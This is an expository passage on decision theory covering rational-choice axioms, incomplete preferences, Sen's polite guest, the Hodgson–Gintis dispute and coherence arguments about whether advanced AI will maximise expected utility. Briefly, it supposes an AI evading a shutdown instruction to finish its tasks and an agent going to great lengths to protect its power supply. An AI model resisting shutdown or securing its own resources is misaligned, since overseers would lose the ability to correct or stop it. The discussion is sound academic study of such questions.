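Hubin agrees that the principle is empty if choice defines preference, but he thinks the problem is the definition. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she believes this will help, but only standing up to her mother would. Her own ends give her a reason to act differently, so the principle can be used to correct her choice.

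Hubin even lets the Humean criticise what Amelia wants for its own sake. If she cannot have a healthy relationship, and wishing for one uses up effort she needs for everything else, she has a reason to try to lose the wish. But the Humean cannot call the wish irrational in itself. Hubin thinks that demanding this begs the question, because a central part of the Humean view is that ultimate ends are not open to such criticism.

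He finds Korsgaard's last step puzzling, since "you ought to pursue what you really want" is just what Humeans believe. But he grants that their view combines two principles. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. The second, which is not about means, is that an agent's reasons come ultimately from what the agent desires or values. Korsgaard therefore seems right that the view needs more than means-end reasoning. But under the second principle each agent has reason to pursue its own ends, whatever they are, and a further argument is needed to show that there is an end every agent must have.

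Some philosophers also question whether wanting something gives anyone a reason to pursue it. Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees switched off, and could not see how this disposition gave the man even a slight reason to do so. Hubin agrees about the radios, because a disposition alone is not a value. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, for example, without valuing it. But he suspects that Quinn would be equally unmoved if the man also felt pleasure at each radio and regret about the ones he missed. The real disagreement seems to be that Humeans think caring about something is enough to give an agent reasons, while Quinn and Korsgaard do not.

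*Against All Reason* avoids the dispute by denying that there is any instrumental norm of reason. A genuine norm must be one that agents can violate and that we can reasonably expect them to follow, and the paper argues that no interpretation of "take the means to your ends" meets both conditions. Economists who use utility theory only to describe choices could accept this, because describing choices requires no norm, but those who offer the theory as advice would still have to explain why anyone should follow it.

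## The view that the axioms rule out some values

Some values are about how preferences fit together, and these can conflict with specific axioms. A person may believe, for example, that two goods have no ranking, or that no benefit is worth any risk of a particular wrong. The neutral view holds that a consistent agent may want anything, but a theory that insists on every axiom rules out convictions like these, so it is less neutral than it seems.

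The conflicts arise when we describe outcomes in the ordinary way, as a career, an apple or a treat for one of two children. A defender of the theory can often remove them by describing the outcomes in more detail. The defender can also say that the axiom is a modelling convenience, that it defines the cases the theory applies to, or that it is a real requirement of reason and the value that conflicts with it is a mistake. How good these defences are depends a lot on the axiom.

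### Law or the clarinet

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a hint of this argument, applied to preferences, appears in Leonard Savage's work of 1954, and R. Duncan Luce gave a full version in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

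Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument, and uses a salary increase of $1,000 as the improvement. Suppose an agent has these attitudes:

- It prefers neither the legal career nor the musical one.
- It prefers the legal career with an extra $1,000 to the same career without it.
- It does not prefer the legal career with the extra $1,000 to the musical one.

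If the agent's preferences were complete, having no preference between the ordinary legal career and the musical one would mean being indifferent between them. Since the agent prefers the better-paid legal career to the ordinary one, transitivity would then require it to prefer the better-paid legal career to the musical one. It has no such preference, so it violates completeness or transitivity. People who use the argument usually keep transitivity and conclude that the agent has a preferential gap, which means that it neither ranks the two careers nor is indifferent between them. With such a gap, slightly improving one career need not settle the choice.

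One objection is that the person may not know which career is better. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is less plausible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to you than the first, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing.

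Chang also gives an argument that does not depend on any particular comparison. Law is better than music if the lawyer's salary is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. If one dollar can never change law from the worse career to the better one, then raising the salary a dollar at a time must lead to a salary at which law is neither better nor worse. The careers cannot be equally good at that salary. If they were, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would change law from worse to better after all.

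This resembles the old puzzle in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, and some philosophers, notably John Broome, think that both arise from vagueness. On their view it is indeterminate whether law is better, worse or equally good, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang denies that the hard cases are borderline cases of this kind. She proposes that the careers are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare.

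Vagueness and parity both pose a problem for utility theory. A utility function gives each career a definite position, but if their ranking is vague, no definite positions are exactly right. If the careers are on a par, the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent, and a single scale of numbers cannot represent this. Only the explanation from ignorance does not challenge completeness.

For some people, refusing to rank two things is part of what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Raz's example of a person who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks the indignation this causes comes partly from the belief that money and companionship are not comparable, and that people must believe this to qualify for certain relationships. He rejects the view that companionship is worth more than money, because people who took the money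 would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Even so, the attitude Raz describes is familiar, and an agent with complete preferences cannot have it.

### Utility without completeness

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) developed a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents with preferential gaps. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as advice. In one of his examples, a person prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, the person prefers the gamble, but is unwilling to name the exact chances at which the preference changes.

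Without completeness, a utility function represents preferences in a weaker sense. If the agent prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), but u(x) > u(y) no longer implies that preference. Suppose an agent judges careers by two standards and weakly prefers one career to another only if it scores at least as high on both. An extra $1,000 makes a career slightly better by each standard.

| Career | Comfort | Artistic life |
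|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 4 |
| Law with $1,000 more | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 6 |

The agent prefers the better-paid legal career to the ordinary one, but its preferences don't rank either of them against the clarinet. Adding the two scores gives 10 for the ordinary legal career, 10.2 for the better-paid one and 10 for the clarinet. This sum is a utility function in Aumann's sense, although it ranks the better-paid legal career above the clarinet and the agent does not. The sum that counts artistic life twice is also a utility function in this sense, and it gives 14, 14.3 and 16. An agent that maximises it would choose the clarinet instead of the better-paid legal career. With either function, the agent never takes an option when it prefers another that is available.

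The two columns together preserve all the information about the preferences. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) reports that a family of utility functions can represent any transitive ranking, with or without gaps, if we count x as weakly preferred to y only when every function in the family assigns x at least as high a value as y. A single function of Aumann's kind may not exist without further assumptions. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) admitted that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as the two columns do here, or if his counterpart of the continuity axiom is strengthened.

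An agent with gaps in its preferences can still prefer one gamble to another. In a puzzle from Caspar Hare, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent chooses between two acts whose results depend on a coin toss. The first act leads to the better-paid legal career on heads and a better-paid clarinet career on tails. The second leads to the ordinary clarinet career on heads and the ordinary legal career on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the results. But if $1,000 also adds 0.1 to both of the clarinettist's scores, the first act averages 5.1 on each standard and the second averages 5. Hare argues that the agent should choose the first act, and the rule that every standard must agree gives the same answer.

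Some economists defend completeness by defining preference as choice. As Hausman notes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, people always do something, even if they refuse to choose, so on this definition they always reveal a preference. But someone who picks law today might have picked the clarinet on another day without any change of mind. The definition would have to treat this person as indifferent, and they are not, because a small improvement to one career would not settle their choice.

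Hausman's own suggestion, that completeness only marks where the theory applies, is more plausible, but it may still draw the boundary too narrowly. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified if no available option is better, and the lawyer and the clarinettist both meet that standard. *Small Amendment Arguments* also concludes that arguments of this kind need not reveal a problem for rational choice. An agent that follows Sen's rule may need a further policy to stop it from trading the better-paid legal career for music and then music for the ordinary legal career. This is a reason to plan ahead, but it's not obvious that the agent must also rank every option.

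Completeness also matters to people who train AI systems on human comparisons. The usual method forces a person to pick one of two answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who cannot compare the answers will look irrational to the system, because they may choose differently when they see the same pair again. They recommend dropping completeness from the model of the person.

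### Differences too small to taste

Transitivity is more plausible than completeness as a requirement of reason, but it also rules out some values. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about differences in sweetness that they can taste. Given a row of a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, they are indifferent between every cup and its neighbour. Transitivity then implies that they are indifferent between the first cup and the last, even though they can easily taste the difference.

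Hausman mentions this pattern as a difficulty for inferring preferences from choices, and does not think it is irrational. He still thinks that transitivity follows from the meaning of "better than". To satisfy both ideas, the drinker has to say that some neighbouring cups differ in value although they taste the same. This is a small but real change in what the drinker cares about.

### Absolute priority

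Suppose Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The ranking is complete and transitive, but Mandler credits Gérard Debreu with showing in 1954 that no utility function represents it when both qualities can vary continuously.

Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. The pair (x, y) stands for a car with efficiency x and acceleration y, each of which can be any real number. Suppose a utility function u represents Helen's preferences. For each efficiency a, she prefers (a, 2) to (a, 1), so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1), and the numbers between these two utilities form an interval. If b is greater than a, she prefers (b, 1) to (a, 2), so u(b, 1) > u(a, 2). The interval for b therefore lies above the interval for a, so no two intervals overlap.

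Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so we could pick a different rational number for each value of a. But all the rational numbers fit in a single list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers. There are too few rational numbers to give every value of a its own, so u cannot exist.

The proof works only if efficiency has uncountably many levels (too many to list). If Helen rates both qualities in whole numbers from 0 to 9, the function u = 10x + y represents her ranking exactly, because one more point of efficiency adds 10 and the greatest loss of acceleration subtracts only 9. A car rated (3, 0) scores 30 and a car rated (2, 9) scores 29, so Helen buys the first. Acceleration still matters only when two cars are equally efficient.

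More generally, if the options can be listed, one can assign them utilities one at a time, because there is always another number between any two. A utility function also exists when acceleration, y, varies continuously, provided efficiency, x, comes in whole numbers. For y ≥ 0, u = x + y/(1 + y) works because the fraction never reaches 1.

We can also keep the continuum and represent each option with a list of numbers instead of a single number. Chipman (1960) showed in *The Foundations of Utility* that such lists, compared like words in a dictionary, can represent any complete and transitive ranking. Representing Helen's ranking takes only two numbers for each car.

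Hausman calls continuity trivial when there are not uncountably many options, and says it is hard to see what would be irrational about violating it. For choices without risk, this is a good defence. Real cars come in a finite number of models, and the continuum is there for the economist's convenience. (Strictly, a ranking of a countable set can still have jumps in it, but it always has a utility function.)

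The defence is weaker under risk, because probabilities can vary continuously even when there are only three outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are a gain, no change, and the death of an innocent person. The agent prefers the gain to no change but refuses any gamble that risks the death, as Arlo might refuse every risk of torture. So no gamble between the gain and the death is exactly as good as no change, which violates continuity.

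Giving the forbidden result a very low but finite utility does not make the agent refuse every gamble that risks it. Let the gain have utility 1, no change 0 and the forbidden result −K. A gamble with a chance q of the forbidden result, and the gain otherwise, has expected utility (1 − q) − qK, which is positive whenever q is less than 1/(1 + K). If K is a million, the agent accepts any chance smaller than about one in a million. If we set the utility at minus infinity, every gamble with some chance of the forbidden result has the same expected utility, so the agent does not care whether the chance is 1% or 99%.

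An agent with absolute priorities would instead minimise the chance of the forbidden result first, and then maximise the chance of the gain. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so only continuity excludes it. Debreu's proof applies again, with the chance of the forbidden result in place of fuel efficiency, so no utility function of any kind represents the ranking.

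If chances here too lay on a grid, with steps of one in a billion, a penalty K greater than a billion would reproduce the agent's ranking exactly, because reducing the chance of the forbidden result by one step would always outweigh any change in the chance of the gain. A defender of continuity can therefore argue that a large enough penalty is as good as absolute priority in practice. But each penalty works only down to some smallest chance, which someone has to choose.

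The stronger objection to absolute priority is that it is hard to live by. Almost everything a person does has some tiny chance of killing somebody. An agent that gave absolute priority to avoiding such deaths would give up any other gain to reduce the chance from two in a billion to one in a billion, so its other values would rarely affect its choices.

An agent that ignores chances below a threshold, say one in a million, can violate independence. Suppose a gamble has a two-in-a-million chance of the forbidden result and otherwise gives the gain. The agent prefers no change to this gamble. If each option is then mixed with a 75% chance of no change, the gamble's chance of the forbidden result falls to one in two million. The agent ignores that chance, so it now prefers the option with the gamble.

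Benavoli and colleagues propose that an AI system should give absolute priority to an instruction to shut down, so that no benefit from finishing its other tasks could justify evading the instruction. Their argument is mathematical and does not show that anyone can train a system to have such preferences. Still, it is a reason to treat continuity as optional, since here a designer would choose to violate it.

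### Tossing a coin for the treat

Independence rules out caring about the fairness of a lottery itself. The economist Peter Diamond gave the standard example in 1967, and Mark Machina later retold it as a story about a parent. A parent has one indivisible treat and two children, Ann and Bob. The parent is indifferent about which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either, because a coin toss gives both children a chance.

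In outcome A, Ann gets the treat, and in outcome B, Bob does. The parent is indifferent between A and B. By independence, mixing each equally with B preserves the indifference, so the coin toss, ½A + ½B, is as good as ½B + ½B, which is the same as giving the treat to Bob. Expected utility gives the same answer, since A and B have equal utility and the coin toss has the average of the two.

A parent violates the axiom only by strictly preferring the coin toss, for example by being willing to pay a little to use the coin. Tossing it merely to break a tie is consistent with the axiom. If the parent slightly prefers giving the treat to Ann, perhaps because she would enjoy it more, independence implies that giving it to her is better than tossing the coin, but many parents would still toss it.

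*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that even very weak forms of this concern for fair chances conflict with independence. It also points out that Andreoni and Miller's model of altruism cannot express the concern if the model is extended to lotteries by taking expected utilities. For example, an agent that maximises the smaller of two payoffs cares a great deal about equal shares. But it gives a utility of 0 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it also gives 0 to a coin toss between them and sees no point in equal chances.

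Diamond was arguing against John Harsanyi, who in 1955 had used the axioms of expected utility to argue for a utilitarian view of what is good for society. Segal summarises Harsanyi's replies in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*. Harsanyi replied that a lottery does not produce equality, because in the end one person has the good and the other does not. He also replied that a planner who hopes the coin will make the decision morally easier is fooling himself, since he does not have to follow it. Both points are true, but neither is an objection to a parent who wants the children to have equal chances, which the coin does provide.

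It is harder to say what the parent should do after the toss. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. The parent can now give Ann the treat or toss again, and supposedly prefers tossing. So the parent should keep tossing, and nobody ever gets the treat. The natural answer is that giving Ann the treat now is different from giving it to her at the start, because Bob has already had his chance. This answer seems right, but it relies on Bob's having had a chance, which the description "Ann gets the treat" leaves out.

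The coin-toss argument for independence shows where the two sides disagree. The parent can toss the coin or give the treat to Bob outright. If the coin lands tails, Bob gets the treat either way. If it lands heads, Ann gets it instead of Bob, which the parent considers no better and no worse. The toss therefore never leads to a better result. The parent still prefers it because, when Ann wins, it matters to the parent that Bob could have won. Independence is a plausible requirement for agents that care only about results, but calling it a requirement of reason implies that nobody can reasonably care how those results came about.

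We can model such a parent without the axiom. Segal describes a theory he and Larry Epstein published in 1992 that replaces independence for society's preferences with a different condition and allows a strict preference for randomising. For example, we could score each method by multiplying the two children's chances of getting the treat. Giving the treat to either child outright scores 0 and a fair coin scores ¼.

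### The last apple

In Sen's best-known example, a guest who likes apples takes one when two are left in the bowl. If only one is left, the guest takes nothing, because taking the last apple is rude.

This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. The guest took nothing when an apple was available, and on another occasion took an apple when they could have taken nothing. No single ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" produces both choices. A person who likes cake but never takes the largest slice breaks the axiom in the same way. Offered a medium slice and a large one, they take the medium. If the host adds an even larger slice, they take the large one.

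Some changes of this kind happen because the agent's beliefs change, and have nothing to do with values. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner plans to have salmon, then learns that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, and orders steak instead because the longer menu is evidence that the chef is good. In the apple case, the guest learns nothing from the second apple, which changes only what taking an apple would mean.

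Sen concluded in his 1993 paper *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other by themselves. We have to know what a person is trying to do before we can call two of their choices inconsistent. If the guest wants as much fruit as possible, the choices conflict. If the guest wants fruit but also wants to be polite, the choices are consistent. Sen therefore rejected the idea that rationality imposes conditions on choices alone, whatever the chooser's aims.

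The usual defence is that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes, so the guest has a stable ranking. This defence accepts much of Sen's point, because one must already know that the guest cares about manners to know that the outcomes are different. It also means that an observer can't test the guest's consistency just by recording what the guest eats, because the choices will look inconsistent unless the observer also knows the rule of politeness.

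One could instead treat stability across menus as a simplification. Hausman lists it among the assumptions that economists add to the axioms, usually without stating them. He thinks a more general version, that preferences do not depend on context at all, can hardly be defended even as an extreme idealisation. Assuming stability across menus may do little harm when people are buying groceries, since taking the last item on a shelf is seldom impolite.

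The other options available matter more when people are dealing with each other. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (Anderson 2000) describes experiments in which Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter asked some people to play firms and others to play workers, for real money. The firms often offered higher wages than were justified by the effort they could enforce, and the workers responded by working considerably harder than they had to. Fehr and Gächter explain this by saying that people respond to the intentions they see behind an offer as well as to the incentive. What a wage shows about a firm's intentions depends partly on what else the firm could have offered, so a worker may reasonably respond differently to the same wage when the firm's other options were different.

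## The view that any behaviour maximises some utility function

Sen's polite guest obeys the axioms as long as taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different outcomes. If an observer can draw such distinctions without limit, no behaviour can break the axioms. Diamond objected that expected utility theory excludes a reasonable concern for fairness. Other critics complain that the theory excludes nothing, and that we therefore learn nothing about an agent from hearing that it maximises utility.

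### A robot that only twitches

Theorists usually start with a utility function and work out what an agent with that function would do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), for example, proves that an optimal policy exists for every utility function in its model. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every history, which is the sequence of its observations and actions so far.

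We can also go in the other direction, starting with any policy and finding a utility function that it maximises:

1. Write down the agent's policy, π, so that π(h) is the action the agent would take after history h.
2. For each history h and action a, let U(h, a) be 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the agent's total utility be the sum of these scores over all its steps.

Over ten steps, an agent that follows π scores 10, the highest possible score. An agent that departs from π even once scores 9 or less. Chance events make no difference, because following π scores 1 at every step whatever the agent observes. So π maximises expected utility, and since we assumed nothing about π, we can construct such a utility function for every policy. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) gives a short version of this argument and cites Rohin Shah and Eric Drexler for its application to AI.

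If a robot only twitches, the procedure gives it a utility function that is 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else, and the robot maximises this function. Nobody can cheat the robot through a series of trades either, because it never trades. The procedure also works for a program that always picks the alphabetically first option. If random numbers control the robot's motors, we can set U to 1 for every movement the numbers might produce. These movements then tie for best, so picking one of them at random is optimal.

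The procedure needs a correction if the agent's actions affect how many steps it will take. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for three twitches, but the robot could spend its first step plugging itself in and then twitch nine times. Twitching from the start scores 3 and plugging in first scores 0 + 9 = 9, so the robot that only twitches no longer maximises U.

The remedy is to score 0 for the first departure from π and for every step after it. Plugging in first then scores 0, and plugging in after two twitches scores 2, which is still less than 3. In general, an agent that departs from π keeps only the points it earned beforehand, while an agent that follows π earns those points and at least one more. A minor drawback is that every action scores 0 after a departure, so every policy, including π, is optimal from there on.

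The battery example also shows how the robot differs from an agent that wants to twitch as much as possible. Such an agent would plug itself in, and might go to great lengths to protect its power supply. The robot just twitches until its battery runs out. In a room without a socket the two might behave identically, so an observer could describe both with the same utility function even though only one is trying to achieve anything.

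We can describe everything as a maximiser even more simply by using the constant utility function that fits any record of purchases, because it makes every act optimal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that if we allow constant utility functions, every variable in a causal model counts as a rational agent. No behaviour could contradict this description, because it makes no substantial predictions. The robot's utility function looks more informative because it singles out one policy, but we had to know the policy to write the function down.

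To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent "non-trivial" only if the way it responds to what it observes sometimes changes when the rest of the system works differently. The twitching robot fails this condition. But a device whose responses varied in this way for no good reason would pass, even with a constant utility function, so the condition solves only part of the problem.

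### Two free variables

Expected utility depends on an agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its values, expressed as utilities. An observer who may attribute any beliefs and values to the agent can use either to explain away an apparent mistake.

Suppose Maya leaves her umbrella at home although the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. We assume that being dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, carrying one is worth 8 in any weather, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, compared with 8 for carrying it. We can make her choice optimal by changing either the probability of rain or the utilities.

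| Attributed to Maya | Chance of rain | Utility of getting wet | Leave the umbrella | Take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 80% | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Different belief | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Different value | 80% | 9 | 9.2 | 8 |

In the second row Maya distrusts the forecast, and in the third she hardly minds the rain. Her choice that morning fits both explanations.

Bales adds in a note that fixing the utilities does not make the theory informative if the probabilities remain free. This is true only if we may choose the agent's beliefs about what its acts lead to. Suppose Maya cares only about money and burns a £10 note. No belief about the weather makes burning it her best option. But if we may suppose she believes that burning the note will bring her £1,000, we can explain why she burns it.

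Bales also shows how to explain a circular series of trades, which looks like a violation of transitivity. An agent with an apple pays a penny to exchange it for a banana, another penny to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. It now has what it started with, minus three pence. The agent seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots.

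However, the agent's utilities might depend on the date. Suppose a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3 are each worth 1, any other fruit at those times is worth 0, and each penny is worth 0.1. The agent's options are then as follows.

| Trades it accepts | Fruit at times 1, 2 and 3 | Utility of the fruit | Cost of the pennies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | apple, apple, apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
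| The first | banana, banana, banana | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The first two | banana, carrot, carrot | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| All three | banana, carrot, apple | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Accepting every trade is the best plan for this agent. The numbers are contrived, but nothing in the axioms forbids them.

Bales criticises an argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. He concludes that even if they will, we can infer nothing from this alone about what they will do. To predict their behaviour, we have to assume limits on the utilities and probabilities they could plausibly have. We might assume, for example, that their beliefs roughly follow the evidence, or that their utility functions are fairly simple. He considers this need a serious drawback, because the original argument seemed to give predictions from very few assumptions, and it is hard to know much about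 the values of systems that nobody has built. Assuming a simple utility function is also not enough by itself, since few are simpler than the twitching robot's.

### The dispute between Hodgson and Gintis

Economists have argued about this for much longer. Paul Samuelson wrote of utility maximisation in 1937, a year before he proposed revealed preference, that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result from such an assumption". The economist Geoffrey Hodgson quotes this approvingly in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012), which distinguishes two claims that people often confuse.

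Experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise payoffs, meaning explicit rewards such as money. In some of them, players of the ultimatum game turn down low offers. Hodgson argues that no experiment could refute the separate claim that people maximise utility. If someone chooses an option worth $4 over one worth $5, a defender of the theory can suppose that they enjoy losing or like to see others win.

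Circular choices are not conclusive evidence against utility maximisation either. A diner who orders steak over fish one day and fish over steak another may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson generalises this with the formula U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is everything else about the situation. E always changes at least slightly between two choices, so the person's choices of X can form any pattern even if f never changes.

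Hodgson therefore thinks that the theory's apparent successes come from assumptions that economists add to it. His main example is Becker's predictions. He also imagines answering "Why did the chicken cross the road?" with "to maximize its utility", which gives no information about the chicken's motives or the road.

Herbert Gintis wanted to use the rational actor model to unify the behavioural sciences. Hodgson replied in *Rationality versus program-based behavior* (2007) that the evidence does not refute the model, but that the model depends on auxiliary assumptions throughout. Gintis and Helbing accepted part of this criticism when they proposed a similar framework for sociology in *Homo Socialis* (2015). They wrote that the rational choice model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences", and that finding out what people want and why requires psychology and evolutionary theory.

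In this account, maximisation is a convenient way to analyse the choices of an agent called Alice, who is not "trying" to maximise anything. Similarly, one might predict an expert billiards player's shots by solving differential equations. The framework is useful because it puts very different values into one model. For example, Alice may care about honesty or loyalty for its own sake and can weigh it against her income.

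Gintis and Helbing also discuss a case like that of Luce and Raiffa's diner. Alice prefers fish to steak only if the restaurant also serves lobster, because that suggests its fish is fresh. They would describe the options more carefully, treating fish that is probably fresh and fish that probably isn't as different outcomes.

Hodgson objects to this kind of adjustment, but it can be tested. If freshness explains Alice's choices, she should order the fish even in a restaurant without lobster once she learns that it was caught that morning. If she still orders steak, the explanation has failed. Someone could always save the framework by inventing another explanation, but a particular account of what Alice values can still turn out to be wrong.

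In *A Trojan Horse for Sociology?* (2015), Hodgson agreed with Gintis and Helbing's description of the model but thought it exposed the model's weakness. He argued that if the model merely expresses behaviour, it cannot explain why people punish cheats or feel moral obligations. In *Altruism and morality* (2025), he adds that policymakers who want to guide behaviour need to understand what motivates it. But he concedes some force to the defence that utility theory is a universal framework from which more specific explanations can start. The two sides now agree about much of what the model can do, and differ mainly over the value of a common framework.

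They also use "utility" differently. Hodgson says that utility maximisation is unfalsifiable but not a tautology, because people might be maximising nothing. This makes sense if utility is a hidden quantity that people may or may not be increasing. But if "maximises utility" means only that some function fits the behaviour, and we may define that function over whole histories, then the claim is a tautology, true of everything, including the twitching robot.

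The same ambiguity affects what Hodgson says about altruism. He argues that real altruism is incompatible with utility maximisation, because an altruist may accept a loss that the satisfaction of helping doesn't make up for, while in the theory no voluntary act lowers the agent's utility. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the theory can fit any behaviour. An altruist can choose to have less utility if utility means welfare, but if it means position in a ranking, the altruist takes the highest-ranked option and may still be worse off. Gintis and Helbing explicitly reject the definition of utility as welfare.

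### Attending to the axioms

The philosopher James Dreier made a similar criticism of utility theory as advice in *Rational preference* (1996). Suppose someone tells you to maximise your expected utility. If your preferences violate the axioms, no utility function represents them, so there is nothing for you to maximise. If they satisfy the axioms, whatever you most prefer already has the highest expected utility, so you need no further instruction. The advice is misleading because it suggests that utility exists independently of your preferences and that you should try to increase it. Dreier's alternative advice is to "Attend to the Axioms".

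Jill's choice between a pineapple and a coin toss between bread and carrots shows the difference. The pineapple had an expected utility of 0.6, and the coin toss had 0.65.

Now suppose she compares the two options directly and firmly prefers the pineapple. The calculation shows that her judgments are inconsistent, but not that choosing the pineapple would lose her 0.05 units of something valuable. She could change her mind about the coin toss or decide that she had overrated carrots, and the axioms do not favour either revision. If the utility of carrots is only 0.1, the coin toss averages 0.55, which is less than the utility of the pineapple.

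Calculating expected utilities can still be useful, particularly for complicated gambles about which Jill has no firm preference. But the calculation only works out what her simpler preferences imply, assuming she accepts the axioms.

The charge of emptiness is also weaker when the axioms are used as advice. An observer may not know whether a banana at noon and a banana at one o'clock are different outcomes for Jill, but Jill usually does. If the hour makes no difference to her, she cannot honestly use it to excuse a circular preference.

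### What the argument leaves standing

The construction of U shows that any policy maximises some function of histories and actions. This is as true of the twitching robot as of a person or a chess program, so it is not evidence for or against an agent having goals. A robot could even contain an excellent model of the world and predict the result of every available action, yet only twitch because nothing connects the model to its motors.

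Bales separates the claim that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility from the claim that it has explicit utilities and calculates with them. The second claim is about how the system works inside, and it could be false. If we learned that a machine stores a utility function and searches for the highest-scoring actions, we would have a much better reason to expect it to pursue something.

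It also doesn't follow that every utility theory is empty. The procedure works only because U can depend on the whole history and on the action itself. Suppose instead that the fruit trader's utility depends only on the fruit and money it holds after each trade, in the same way each time, and that it always prefers more money. Writing its holdings as a fruit and the money it has gained or lost, its three trades would require:

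- u(banana, −1) > u(apple, 0)
- u(carrot, −2) > u(banana, −1)
- u(apple, −3) > u(carrot, −2)

Together these imply u(apple, −3) > u(apple, 0), so the agent would be better off with an apple and three pence less. This contradicts the assumption about money, so no utility function of this kind fits.

A record of purchases can fail GARP for the same reason, since that test also fixes in advance what the goods are.

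Hodgson could reply that the trader's circumstances changed between one trade and the next. That may be true, but it would contradict the hypothesis being tested, which was that the trader has one stable ranking of fruit and money. Hodgson compares his argument to the Duhem–Quine thesis, the claim that we can never test a scientific hypothesis without relying on other assumptions. That thesis applies to physics as well, so it is not a special objection to economics.

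The test depends on a prior decision about which differences between outcomes may count, and the axioms do not determine that decision. But a utility function over fixed outcomes can be useful for predicting new choices. If the trader consistently ranked apples above carrots, we could expect it to refuse to give up an apple for a carrot tomorrow. We cannot use the dated utilities that explained its circular trades to predict its choices at time 4, because we have not yet assigned a utility to any fruit it might hold then.

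## The view that capable agents are pushed towards maximising utility

Many people who worry about advanced AI think capable machines will come to act as expected utility maximisers, because an agent that does anything else loses things it values, and capable agents avoid pointless losses. If this coherence argument works, we can predict how an artificial agent's preferences fit together before we know what it wants. By contrast, an observer can write down a utility function for the twitching robot only after learning what it does.

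### Paying to go round in a circle

Bales traces the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2007 and 2008, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who developed it in 2015. The usual illustration is an agent with circular preferences, like the one with the apple, the banana and the carrot. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to nothing. It pays a small fee for each swap, from apple to quince to pear and back to apple.

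The three fees are a loss by the agent's own standards, because it could have spent the money on fruit. At a penny a swap, a thousand rounds would cost it £30. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

A capable agent might look ahead, which would help here. It can foresee that if it accepts the pear, it will then pay to swap it for an apple. It prefers the quince to an apple, so it refuses the pear and stops after one swap, having paid a penny for a fruit it prefers to the one it had.

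Other offers catch even an agent that looks ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses pumps of this kind in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the agent has no fruit and knows in advance that it will face these choices:

1. Buy an apple for a penny, or go on to step 2.
2. Take a free pear, or go on to step 3.
3. Take a free quince or a free apple.

At step 3 the agent would take the quince. So at step 2 it is choosing between a pear and a quince, and would take the pear. At step 1 it is therefore choosing between an apple for a penny and a free pear, and it buys the apple. It could have had the same apple for free by going on twice.

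### Coherence as a pressure

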